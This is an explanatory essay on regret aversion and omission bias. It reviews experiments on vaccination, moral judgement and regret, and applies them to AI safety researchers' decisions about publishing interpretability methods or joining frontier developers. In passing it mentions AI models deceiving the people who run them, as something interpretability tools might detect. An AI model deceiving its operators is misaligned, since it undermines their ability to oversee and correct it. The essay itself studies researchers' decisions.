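# Regret aversion and omission bias in AI safety research choices

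## What are regret aversion and omission bias, and which research choices might they affect?

Psychologists and economists have studied regret aversion and omission bias since the 1980s. Regret aversion is the tendency to give up some expected benefit to avoid later regret. Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm done by not acting. Both can make doing nothing attractive. They may matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because work that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful.

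Suppose a researcher has built a new interpretability method, a way to see what a model computes internally. A company could use it to check whether a model is deceiving the people who run it. An engineer could also use it to find out why one network design works better than another, and then build a stronger model. If the researcher publishes the method and a dangerous model follows, she may be able to trace it back to her paper. But if she withholds the method and a deceptive model goes undetected, she'll probably never learn that her method would have caught it.

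*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers discuss their work, treats this as a general problem, since the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more it probably helps people improve models too. *Interpretability externalities case study* recounts at least one real case, in which a December 2022 paper proposing a language model design called H3 credited earlier interpretability work at the AI company Anthropic as an inspiration. H3 replaces attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word in a text to the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation with attention, but only slightly more than doubles it with H3.

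People disagree about how much this matters. A commenter on the H3 post knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had made it into the best models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention with many fundamental improvements, though it counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability. The researcher in the example has to decide without knowing whether her method will lead to such improvements.

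### Regret and omission

Regret is the painful judgement that the outcome would have been better if one had chosen differently. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, borrow an example to distinguish it from disappointment: when the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth, the child is disappointed and the parents feel regret. Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel later and considers before choosing. Regret aversion means accepting a worse expected result to reduce that future regret. For example, a regret-averse investor might buy shares in a famous company instead of an obscure one with better prospects, because she would regret her choice if the obscure company failed.

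Zeelenberg and Pieters propose that people anticipate regret when a decision is hard and important and they expect to learn quickly how both the chosen and the rejected option turned out. Decisions in safety research are hard and feel important, but researchers may wait years to learn their effects and may never learn how the rejected option would have turned out. This is a reason to be somewhat careful when applying results about shares and consumer goods to research careers.

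*Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (Baron and Ritov, 2004) defines omission bias as preferring harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. The usual example is a parent who refuses a vaccine that carries a small risk of death and so leaves the child exposed to a larger risk of death from the disease. Baron and Ritov also found that some people have the opposite tendency, action bias.

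The two tendencies can work together. If people expect to feel worse about a harmful act than about a harmful omission, avoiding regret will also mean avoiding action. But each can also occur without the other. Someone can judge a stranger's harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission even when she has no regret of her own to avoid, and someone can take a job only because she fears she would regret turning it down.

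Loss aversion, status quo bias and risk aversion also make people hold back and are easy to confuse with regret aversion and omission bias.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It can occur when no one is harmed. For example, a man shows loss aversion if he would pay $5 for a mug but wants $10 to sell it once he owns it.

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs, as when a customer stays with an insurer although a rival offers a slightly better policy. It is easily confused with omission bias because doing nothing usually preserves the current state. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two using a pair of hypothetical investors. Frank's manager will switch his shares unless he objects. Frank stays silent, the shares are switched, and he ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had objected. Henry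 faces the same choice but objects, keeps his shares, and misses out on $1,200. Most participants expected Henry to feel worse even though he had kept the status quo, which suggests that the extra regret came from acting.

Risk aversion is a preference for a surer result over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff, such as taking $45 in hand over a coin toss for $100. A risk-averse person makes that choice even if nobody ever tosses the coin. Regret aversion depends on what the person expects to find out. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) describes experiments that Zeelenberg ran with colleagues, in which people chose between two equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. When people knew they would hear the safer gamble's result whichever they chose, most chose the safer gamble.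 When they knew they would hear the riskier gamble's result whichever they chose, more of them chose the riskier one. Risk aversion can't explain the shift, because the gambles stayed the same and people were avoiding news about the option they had turned down.

Keeping a paper private similarly protects a researcher from regret, since they rarely learn what publishing it would have achieved. This is an inference from the gambling result, and nobody has shown that safety researchers choose secrecy for this reason.

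### Capabilities and counterfactual impact

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research aims to make those systems more powerful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, uses the word for general abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and making a sequence of decisions. It calls safety work's unintended contribution to these abilities a "capabilities externality".

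Suppose a researcher tries to raise a model's score on a safety measure. The resulting model might score higher on safety and perform about the same on everything else, or it might also become more capable in general. The guide doesn't call the second outcome bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

The choice of target matters in work on truthfulness, because making a model more accurate makes it both more truthful and more capable. The guide therefore encourages safety researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It also recommends measuring how much each new method improves both the safety goal and proxies for general ability, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores.

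Measuring a method's effects also helps with regret, because it gives a worried researcher an estimate to weigh. But a test on today's models shows only what the method does when its inventor uses it, and the largest effects may come from what other people build on it. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* expected that researchers would often not learn which insights had helped capabilities until years after publishing them.

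An action with a real externality may still have little counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If another group would have published the same interpretability method six months later, keeping it private delays the stronger models by at most six months, and safety teams lose up to six months of use. A researcher overestimates her influence if she blames herself for everything that follows from her paper, or if she credits her silence with stopping it.

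People also misjudge omissions by comparing them with the wrong alternative. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, suggest that people excuse an omission by imagining what would have happened had they been absent or ignorant. The researcher can tell herself that the deceptive model would have slipped through if she had never been born. That is true, but she has the tool, so her decision should depend on how the outcome changes with the options she actually has.

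### Three research choices

These tendencies might affect three kinds of decision:

- whether to do a piece of work at all
- whether to publish it or withhold it
- whether to take a role at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models

A safety researcher who joins such a company may make its models safer while also adding to its talent and improving its reputation, so the job raises much the same problem as the interpretability paper.

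No known study has measured regret aversion or omission bias in AI safety researchers. The case that they matter in this field therefore rests on experiments with other people, researchers' reports about themselves, and inference from the two. Some of those reports are consistent with these biases. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed his view to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, warned that people can be paralysed by questions about whether to publish, or miss a chance to do a lot of good by being too conservative. He also thought these questions deserved careful thought, and we can't tell from a remark like his whether regret, blame or an honest estimate of risk is holding people back.

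It would be too simple to assume that omission bias always favours staying out. What counts as the omission depends on the situation:

| Choice | Usual act | Usual omission | When the labels swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Starting a project | Leaving it alone | The project is already running, and someone would have to cancel it |
| Publishing | Releasing the paper | Keeping it private | The paper goes out by default, and someone would have to object |
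| Taking a role | Accepting the job | Declining it | The researcher already works there and would have to resign |

The last row matters most for interpreting the evidence. Omission bias would make outsiders reluctant to join a frontier developer and insiders reluctant to leave one. If only outsiders hesitate, something other than omission bias is probably the cause.

### When a choice is distorted

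Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps us from achieving our goals, including altruistic ones. If the goal is to reduce the risk from AI, a choice is distorted rather than cautious when it would change if someone relabeled the same consequences from act to omission, or if only the chooser's expected feelings or blame changed.

As an example of the relabelling test, suppose two laboratories have different defaults for publishing the same interpretability paper. The first keeps it private until the researcher submits it, while the second puts it online on Friday unless she objects. The paper would have the same readers and uses in both cases. If she would leave it private at the first laboratory and let it go out at the second, the default has determined her choice. Ritov and Baron suggest requiring a decision either way in such cases.

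To test whether feelings and blame are driving her choice, suppose she learns that nobody, including her, could ever trace a stronger model to her paper. The danger to the world is the same as before, so if she now publishes happily, her earlier refusal was mainly protecting her. But blame can also have consequences of its own. If a scandal makes a safety team lose its funding, that is a real harm, and taking it into account isn't a distortion.

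Both tests also work in the other direction. If a researcher rushes out a risky paper because she can't bear the thought of having done nothing, her judgment is as distorted as that of a researcher who hides a useful paper.

Zeelenberg gives a reason to resist the test about feelings. Regret hurts, so it can be rational for someone who predicts it accurately to avoid it. He describes consumers who, after thinking about possible regret, were more likely to buy an expensive, well-known brand than a cheaper one that might have been better. Those consumers paid for some peace of mind with their own money, but when a safety researcher gets peace of mind by shelving a useful tool, other people may bear the consequences. She is still entitled to turn down a job that would make her miserable, as long as she doesn't mistake that reason for a judgement about AI risk.

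There's also a moral objection to the relabelling test. Spranca and colleagues assume that acts and omissions are morally equal when intentions, knowledge and outcomes are the same. Philosophers who accept the doing/allowing distinction reject that assumption because they think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent equal harm. They could say that a researcher who responds to the label is following a principle. The test can show that the label changed her choice, which is a distortion relative to the goal of reducing risk. But it can't settle whether that goal should always override the principle.

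Caution can also be correct, because acts and omissions often differ in ways that matter. Spranca and colleagues point out that harmful acts usually involve worse intentions, while harmful omissions may come from ignorance. In research, a big difference is reversibility. A researcher who withholds a paper can decide to publish it later, but once others have read it, she can't take it back. She is right to consider this because it affects the consequences of her choice.

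Some researchers also expect publication to do more harm than good. Lucius, who gave only his first name in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, thinks that understanding models well enough to detect deception would carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. He may be wrong, and others in the same post disagree with him. But a researcher who withholds her method because she shares his view would also object to its release on Friday, and would withhold it even if nobody could connect her to the result.

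## How strong is the evidence that people judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts?

Nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires about hypothetical situations. People show a fairly clear preference for omissions when they judge someone else, and a weaker one when they choose for themselves. The difference matters for safety research because a researcher deciding whether to publish is making her own choice.

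### The vaccination experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects can kill children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students saw a table of possible death rates from side effects, from 0 to 9 in 10,000, and named the highest the government should accept in a compulsory vaccination programme.

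The disease would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, so if the goal is to keep as many children alive as possible, the limit for vaccine deaths should be 9. Only 9% of the students answered 9 or 10. Another 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no risk at all, which means they would reject the vaccine even if it killed only one child in 10,000.

Some students objected to compulsory vaccination, so a low limit could partly reflect their politics. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked 28 students about a vaccination law and about vaccinating a one-year-old child of their own, and excluded four who had misunderstood the task. On average, the other 24 would vaccinate their own child at a risk of up to about 5.5 in 10,000 and support the law at a risk of up to about 5.8 in 10,000, which is not a significant difference. Cost doesn't explain the low limits either. When the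 price in the first experiment rose from $2 to $10 per child, four students became less willing to vaccinate and three became more willing.

The students in the first experiment were more willing to accept deaths from a vaccine if it would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The number of deaths at each level of risk stayed the same, but 47% now accepted the maximum risk. They seem to have objected mainly to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. In a pilot study, one participant acknowledged that it sounded strange but wrote that they would feel more responsible if their child died after a vaccination than without one.

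Ritov and Baron also found that people were less willing to vaccinate when reminded of information they lacked. In one version of the second experiment, only 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, and parents had no way to find out which ones. The overall risk was unchanged, but twelve students became less willing to vaccinate and only two became more willing. Telling students that only some children were susceptible to the flu had no consistent effect.

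In the final experiment, 40 students said how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. For a vaccine that would kill 10 in 100,000 children, their average answer was 2,584 flu deaths per 100,000. A few people who would almost never vaccinate can greatly raise such an average, so it doesn't mean that the typical student would accept 258 deaths from flu to avoid one from the vaccine.

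### Connolly and Reb's objections

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that such results did not show a general reluctance to vaccinate. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate, whereas most should have declined if most people preferred inaction.

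Connolly and Reb blamed the earlier measures for the misleading impression. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises the criticisms. One is that the experiments made people trade off varying probabilities, when a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might have been a more accurate measure. Another is that some people have fixed beliefs about life and death and won't consider any option that could kill a child.

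The table in Ritov and Baron's first experiment has a related weakness. It ended at a risk of 9 in 10,000, which was also the limit that would save the most lives, so almost any careless answer looked like reluctance to vaccinate. A student with the opposite bias, who would have accepted a risk of 12 in 10,000, had no obvious way to show it. Ritov and Baron write that most of their participants showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where 80% of the students set a limit below 9.

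Connolly and Reb thought regret explained the choices better. People's intentions depended on how much regret they expected to feel if vaccinating, or not vaccinating, turned out badly. This expected regret led some of them to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it. In two follow-up studies, few people mentioned acting or not acting as a reason for their choice.

Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data and argued that omission bias does appear when studies use appropriate methods. They also found a bias toward whatever is normal, but it was too small to explain the omission bias. Their data led them to qualify the original idea by concluding that people respond mostly to whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less to action and inaction as such. They argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people show it.

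Both sides could be right about how many people prefer inaction. Connolly and Reb argue that most people don't, but Baron and Ritov's argument doesn't require a majority. If one in five safety researchers withheld useful work because of omission bias, the field would lose a lot even if the typical researcher was unbiased. The two sides do disagree about vaccination, where Connolly and Reb saw no convincing evidence that the bias plays an important role.

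Studies of real parents haven't settled whether people judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Jamison and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that the laboratory results carry over to real decisions, but they also report criticism of its yes/no questions. The magazine's readers may also not be typical parents. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* links a stronger omission bias in parents to greater reluctance to vaccinate, apparently because those parents expect to feel more culpable for side effects. That is a correlation, and an existing distrust of vaccines may influence parents' answers to both sets of questions.

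Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, found no sign of omission bias in how severe people thought symptoms and side effects were, or in how well they remembered them. That counts against one explanation of how anti-vaccination claims spread, though a person could remember the risks accurately and still prefer not to act.

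### Judging a tennis player

Spranca and colleagues' best-known experiment uses a story about a tennis match, with no vaccines or probabilities. John is about to play the famous Ivan Lendl in the final of a club tournament. At dinner the night before, John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, and Ivan eats it and gets a stomach ache. In another, Ivan orders the dressing himself and John says nothing, though he knows a warning would change Ivan's mind. In both endings, John hopes Ivan will be ill, and John wins the match.

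Fifty-seven students read all the endings and rated how immoral John was. Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness, Ellen, either lies to the police about a car accident or says nothing while they fine the innocent driver. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated her silence as less bad than lying. Among students who saw a difference, the gap averaged 28 points on a 100-point scale, although for five of them it was one point.

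To check whether differing intentions explained these ratings, Spranca and colleagues changed the story so that John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse, and nobody thought the silence was worse. Intention may explain part of the drop from 65% to about 30%, but they had also changed how they asked the question and no longer told people how the match ended.

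Jamison and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 313 American online workers. They preregistered it, putting their predictions and planned analysis on record before collecting data. Some critics suspected that the effect appears only when people compare the endings side by side, so each participant read just one ending of each story.

Jamison and colleagues report their results as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Participants rated the act as more immoral than the omission in both stories, with a d of 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness. The tennis ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the gap was about 11 points out of 100. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who read about the act will give the harsher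 rating about 62% of the time.

Jamison and colleagues measured responsibility by how much compensation participants awarded the victim, and participants also awarded more after an act than after an omission (d = 0.53 for the tennis player and 0.40 for the witness). When John won the match, they still considered his silence wrong, giving it an average immorality score of 64 out of 100, compared with 78 for recommending the dressing.

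These effects are much smaller than the original ones, which Jamison and colleagues converted to d values between about 1.2 and 1.5. Some of the difference probably comes from the study design, because comparing answers from the same person removes much of the variation between people.

The new design also reintroduced a problem that Spranca and colleagues had tried to avoid. Participants who read about the act thought the harm was more intentional than those who read about the omission did (d = 0.28 for the tennis player and 0.58 for the witness). Part of the gap in the replication may therefore reflect this difference in perceived intent rather than a bias.

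Jamison and colleagues also asked how much John and Ellen regretted their behaviour. They expected participants to attribute more regret to someone who had acted, in line with the action effect, the finding that people regret a bad outcome more after action than after inaction. Participants instead attributed slightly more regret to the person who had stayed silent (d = -0.19 for the tennis player and -0.26 for the witness, where negative values mean more regret for inaction), though only the result for the witness was statistically significant.

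This is a poor guide to what a well-meaning researcher would feel, because John and Ellen both wanted to hurt someone. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated regret as a good quality and denied it to the person who had behaved worse. They also suggest that participants may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win.

### Blame and choice

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. They used g, which slightly reduces d because small samples tend to exaggerate it. The overall g was 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. For ratings like those of John, the act would get the harsher rating in about 54% of random pairs at the low end of that interval and about 71% at the high end.

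Some of their tests pointed to publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The effect survived most of the corrections for this bias, but the estimate also seems to depend on the method of analysis. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier version by Yeung with the same number of samples and articles, gave a g of 0.80. According to a poster on that version by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, about 94% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Any single average is therefore a weak guide to how people would respond in a new situation, such as a decision about an interpretability paper.

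In the published analysis, effects were stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. The effect on decisions can be modest. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate two options for a patient with an infection. Doing nothing carried a 20% chance of brain damage, while treatment carried a 15% chance. People rated doing nothing above treatment in only 13% of comparisons. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the risks, people rated treatment above doing nothing in 2%. This gap is evidence of omission bias, but in most cases people favoured the less harmful option.

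DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, argue that psychologists should distinguish people's own choices from their moral judgements of others because the two may have different explanations, and they think expected regret plausibly explains the choices. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, make the same distinction and see wide support for omission bias outside vaccination. Feldman is also an author of the replication and the meta-analysis, so the three papers aren't independent of one another.

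### From questionnaires to research careers

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers and other members of the public. They considered the situations briefly, and the experimenter had usually told them the exact risks or outcomes. None of the experiments asked experts to make technical decisions that would shape a career. A safety researcher may think about a paper for months, ask colleagues for advice, and still have no reliable estimate of the harm it could do.

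The bias may be weaker in her case for two reasons. If Baron and Ritov are right that people mostly object to causing harm directly, publishing should trouble her less than giving a child a fatal vaccine, because a method harms people only if someone else uses it to build a dangerous model. Ritov and Baron also note that people sometimes show the opposite bias when the decision-maker holds a position of responsibility. A researcher who sees preventing an AI disaster as her job may likewise judge harm from doing nothing more harshly than harm from publishing.

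The experiment on missing information points in the other direction. If a researcher publishes her method, she can't tell which readers might misuse it. If she withholds it, she can't tell which models it would have shown to be deceptive. But if she reacts as the students did, only the uncertainty about misuse will deter her.

The evidence about blame may matter to a researcher even if she has no omission bias herself. If her published method contributed to a disaster, other people would probably judge her more harshly than if she had withheld a method that could have prevented one. She might keep her paper private because she correctly expects this reaction.

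## When do people regret acting, and when do they regret holding back?

People usually expect to regret acting more than not acting when the outcome is equally bad. This can reverse when acting was the normal thing to do, and it may also change over time. Fear of regret could therefore make a researcher hold back or act hastily, depending on what she considers normal.

### Two shareholders

In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story about two shareholders. Paul owned shares in company A, considered switching to company B, and decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Both men now hold A, and both would have been $1,200 better off with B. Gilovich and Medvec report in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* that 92% of people thought George would feel more regret.

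Both men hold the same shares and missed the same gain, but George ended up there by acting. His story became the standard example of the action effect. The tennis story didn't show the effect, but John, unlike George, meant to cause harm.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that a bad outcome hurts more when people can easily imagine a better one, an idea Kahneman later developed into norm theory with Dale Miller. People can more easily imagine undoing something unusual than something ordinary. Most shareholders leave their shares alone most of the time, so George can more easily picture having kept his shares than Paul can picture having switched.

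If norm theory is right, the action effect depends on inaction being normal. George's switch seems odd because the story gives him no reason for it. When any sensible person would act, people should instead feel worse about having done nothing. Psychologists call this reversal the inaction effect.

### Football coaches

*The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) tested that prediction on 165 students. Each student read about two football coaches whose teams had both lost a match. Steenland had put in three new players, while Straathof had kept his team unchanged. Some students also read that both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, others that both had won it 4–0, and the rest read nothing about the previous match. The students then said which coach would feel more regret.

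| Previous match | Chose Steenland, who changed his team | Chose Straathof, who didn't | Share choosing Steenland in three experiments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Not mentioned | 41 | 14 | 78% |
| Lost | 18 | 37 | 31% |

After a defeat, 67% of the students in this experiment expected the coach who had done nothing to feel more regret. The last column adds two later experiments, for a total of 130 people per row, and the reversal is about as large.

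Zeelenberg and colleagues think the previous match affects regret by changing how responsible each coach seems. A coach who changes a winning team has only himself to blame if it then loses, whereas a coach who changes a losing team can tell himself that at least he tried. In a second experiment, 75 students rated each coach's responsibility for the defeat from 1 to 7. After an earlier win, they gave the coach who changed his team an average of 4.6 and the coach who didn't 2.9. After an earlier loss, they gave the coach who changed his team 3.2 and the coach who didn't 5.2.

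Ratings of regret mostly followed the same pattern. But when the story left out the previous match, students rated both coaches 4.0 for responsibility and still tended to expect more regret from the one who had acted. So responsibility can't fully explain the action effect.

For people to expect more regret from inaction, an earlier defeat also has to suggest that something needs to change. In a third experiment, both coaches ran amateur teams that lost heavily and then lost again to a local amateur side. When the first opponents were also amateurs, 38 of 50 students expected more regret from the coach who had kept his team. When the first opponents were top professionals, 27 of 50 did, close to an even split. Losing to professionals doesn't show that an amateur coach picked the wrong players.

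A fourth experiment distinguished regret from disappointment. When there had been an earlier loss, 32 of 50 students thought the coach who had kept the same team would feel more regret, but 37 of 50 thought the coach who had changed it would be more disappointed, apparently because the change had raised his hopes. A safety researcher who tries a new approach after an old one fails, and then fails again, might feel more disappointment but less regret than one who keeps the old approach. A survey that measured only how bad they felt could miss this difference.

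All these answers are guesses about how fictional coaches would feel, and Zeelenberg and colleagues warn against treating them as measurements of real regret. The answers are more useful as evidence about anticipated regret, because people have to choose based on the regret they expect, even if they predict it badly.

### What counts as normal

Feldman's *What is normal?* distinguishes three meanings of "normal": what a person has done before, what others expect of them, and what most people do. These can conflict. For example, a researcher who has always published her work, in a field where most people do, may join a team that expects her to keep risky results private. If she publishes a risky result and it causes harm, she has followed her own habits and her field's, but broken her team's norm.

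Norms can come from a job as well as from earlier results. Zeelenberg and colleagues expect firefighters who fail to act at a fire to feel more regret than those who act without success. *Norm theory and the action-effect* (Feldman and Albarracín, 2016) reports four experiments in which varying social norms affected how much regret people attributed to action compared with inaction.

Some psychologists think regret depends less on how easily people can imagine a different outcome than on how well they can defend their choice. Under this theory, called decision justification theory, George suffers because he can't give a good reason for switching. *The effects of action, normality, and decision carefulness on anticipated regret* (2010) presents evidence for the theory.

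The two theories usually make the same prediction because normal choices tend to be easy to defend. Their predictions differ when a researcher does something unusual for good reasons. Norm theory implies that she should feel strong regret, because she can still easily imagine having done the usual thing. Under decision justification theory, her reasons should reduce that regret.

### Goalkeepers and action bias

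Action bias is the tendency to act even when doing nothing would work at least as well. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) looked for it in penalty kicks. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the keeper must choose to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre before he can clearly see where the ball is going.

Bar-Eli and colleagues analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Keepers stayed in the centre for only 18 kicks (6.3%) but saved six (33.3%). They saved 14.2% of kicks when they jumped left and 12.6% when they jumped right. The researchers concluded that keepers would do better to stay in the centre more often. They suggested that keepers jump because jumping is the norm, so conceding a goal feels worse after standing still.

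The 33.3% save rate comes from only 18 kicks and probably exaggerates the benefit of staying in the centre. Ten of those kicks went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks, so these keepers were either lucky or had guessed what the kicker would do. They saved six of the ten and none of the others. A keeper who always stayed in the centre and saved central kicks at the same rate would save about 17% of all kicks. The same calculation gives about 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping right, so staying in the centre still looks best, but by a much smaller margin.

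Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that kickers would aim for the sides if keepers always stayed in the centre, and they say their advice applies only to how kickers currently behave. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) argues that they should have included this interaction in their analysis. It treats each penalty as a game in which the kicker and keeper anticipate each other, and adds data on 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga. It concludes that keepers choose close to optimally on average, and that jumping is a useful rule of thumb.

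The evidence about the keepers' feelings is also weak. Bar-Eli and colleagues surveyed 32 professional keepers in Israel, and 25 considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre. But when asked how bad they would feel about letting in a goal after each choice, 17 gave the same answer for every option, including 15 who gave the highest possible answer. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse after staying and four would feel worse after jumping. If both answers were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

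The study is good evidence that experts can regard action as normal, but weak evidence that fear of regret makes them act too often. Goalkeepers also learn immediately whether a choice failed and face the same decision many times, so they have more chances than a safety researcher to correct a bad habit.

### Regret over a lifetime

Gilovich and Medvec noticed that the action effect conflicts with how people talk about their lives. In their telephone survey of 60 adults, 75% said that, looking back, they regretted things they hadn't done more than things they had. In a second study, 77 people described 213 regrets. Ten were about events beyond their control, and 63% of the rest were about failures to act. Eleven regrets were about not pursuing an interest, and none were about wasting time on one.

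Researchers have proposed that actions cause more regret soon afterwards and inactions cause more in the long run. To test people's intuitions about this, they told 80 students about Dave, who stays at his university, and Jim, who transfers to another. Both end up unhappy with their choice. Of the students, 76% thought Jim would feel more regret at first, but 64% thought Dave would feel more in the long run.

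Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons why people tend to regret inaction more than action in the long run. People can often repair a bad action, for example by leaving a job they shouldn't have taken. They also lose touch with the fears that once held them back. For example, Cornell graduates thought an extra course would have disrupted their student lives less than current students thought it would disrupt theirs. The losses from inaction can also keep growing, because a person can always imagine another good thing that might have happened.

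The first reason may apply poorly to publishing, which can't be undone, so regret about a harmful paper might last longer than these studies suggest.

In *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, Yeung (2021) repeated four of the original studies with 988 online participants. Three studies supported the original pattern, but with weaker effects. Yeung and Feldman published the work in 2022, and FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*.

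Yeung reports the results as V, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree. In the telephone study, V fell from 0.50 to 0.25, meaning the share choosing inaction fell from 75% to roughly 62%. In the story about Dave and Jim, the share who expected Jim to initially feel more regret fell from 76% to roughly 62%, and the share who expected Dave to later feel more regret fell from 64% to roughly 58%.

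In the study that didn't replicate, Gilovich and Medvec had 32 people recall their own most regrettable action and inaction from the past week and from their whole lives. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but for their whole lives, 84% regretted the inaction more. When Yeung repeated the study, people didn't clearly regret one more than the other for either period.

In *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, Richardson and Gilovich (2023) asked 2,600 visitors to a museum in Chicago the same question. Of those who considered the last few days, 58% regretted an action more than a failure to act, compared with 51% of those who considered their whole lives. Regret shifted towards inaction over the longer period, but only to a roughly even split. Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication and suggest that many visitors may have been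 too young to have built up lifelong regrets.

A long-run tendency to regret inaction is therefore much less certain than the 84% suggests. Yeung suggests the results may also be mixed because "action" meant different things in different studies. It meant making a change in the story about Dave and Jim, but doing something in the study of personal regrets. A researcher who stays at a frontier developer for ten years does a great deal without making a change, so results about one kind of action may not apply to the other.

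Yeung also found that people considered action more responsible than inaction in both the short and the long run. This doesn't fit well with the idea that responsibility drives regret, because in the same stories regret shifted towards inaction over time.

Long-term regrets may also hurt less. Kahneman argued that people are mostly wistful about things they never did, and that this doesn't trouble them very much. He then worked on three studies with his opponents, Gilovich and Medvec. They report in *Varieties of regret* that regretted actions mainly provoked "hot" emotions such as anger. If a young researcher expects to feel only wistful about turning down a job, that expectation may do little to make her accept it.

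### Alternatives that stand out

Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Regret* (2026), argue that regret may depend less on whether a person acted than on which alternatives hold their attention. In their first two experiments, with 52 and 98 people, participants bet on one of 36 numbers. In some rounds, a banner listed certain numbers as "hot", or lucky. After each loss, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winner.

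Regret was higher when an unchosen hot number won than when there was no banner. The difference was about 5.5 points in the smaller experiment, where the 95% interval included zero, and 3.7 points in the larger one, where it didn't. Longer lists of hot numbers produced less regret, perhaps because no single alternative stood out.

The banner was also a useful tip in the smaller experiment, because the winner always came from the hot list when there was one, so some of the extra regret may have been reasonable. The third experiment avoided that problem by having 48 people make their own shortlists, which had no effect on the odds, before choosing a block to mine for emeralds in a game. Making a shortlist still raised regret by about 7 points.

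In all three experiments, people regretted not choosing the winner more than they regretted choosing the loser. The gap was about 16 points in the first experiment, 11 in the second and 8 in the third. Petrova and colleagues call this omission regret exceeding commission regret.

It doesn't directly contradict the shareholder result, because every participant acted. They missed the winning option by choosing another, whereas Paul left his shares alone. The questions also drew attention to the winning option, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that asking about both kinds of regret after the same loss may have affected the answers.

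The experiments show that a person can regret the same decision both as a bad choice and as a missed opportunity. Suppose a safety researcher stays at a university after a frontier developer offers her a job. If that offer is the only alternative she considers, she may regret staying more than if she had considered sixteen similar jobs. Her regret would then be a poor guide to how good the offer was.

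### Which mistake would a safety researcher fear?

Applying these experiments to safety research is an inference. Suppose two researchers have developed the same interpretability method. They agree on how likely it is to catch deceptive models and how likely it is to speed up capabilities research, but disagree about what a responsible person would normally do.

The first researcher treats "do no harm" as the norm, so she sees keeping a risky method private as ordinary good conduct. She will probably fear publishing it, because if someone then used it to build a dangerous model, she could easily imagine having kept quiet.

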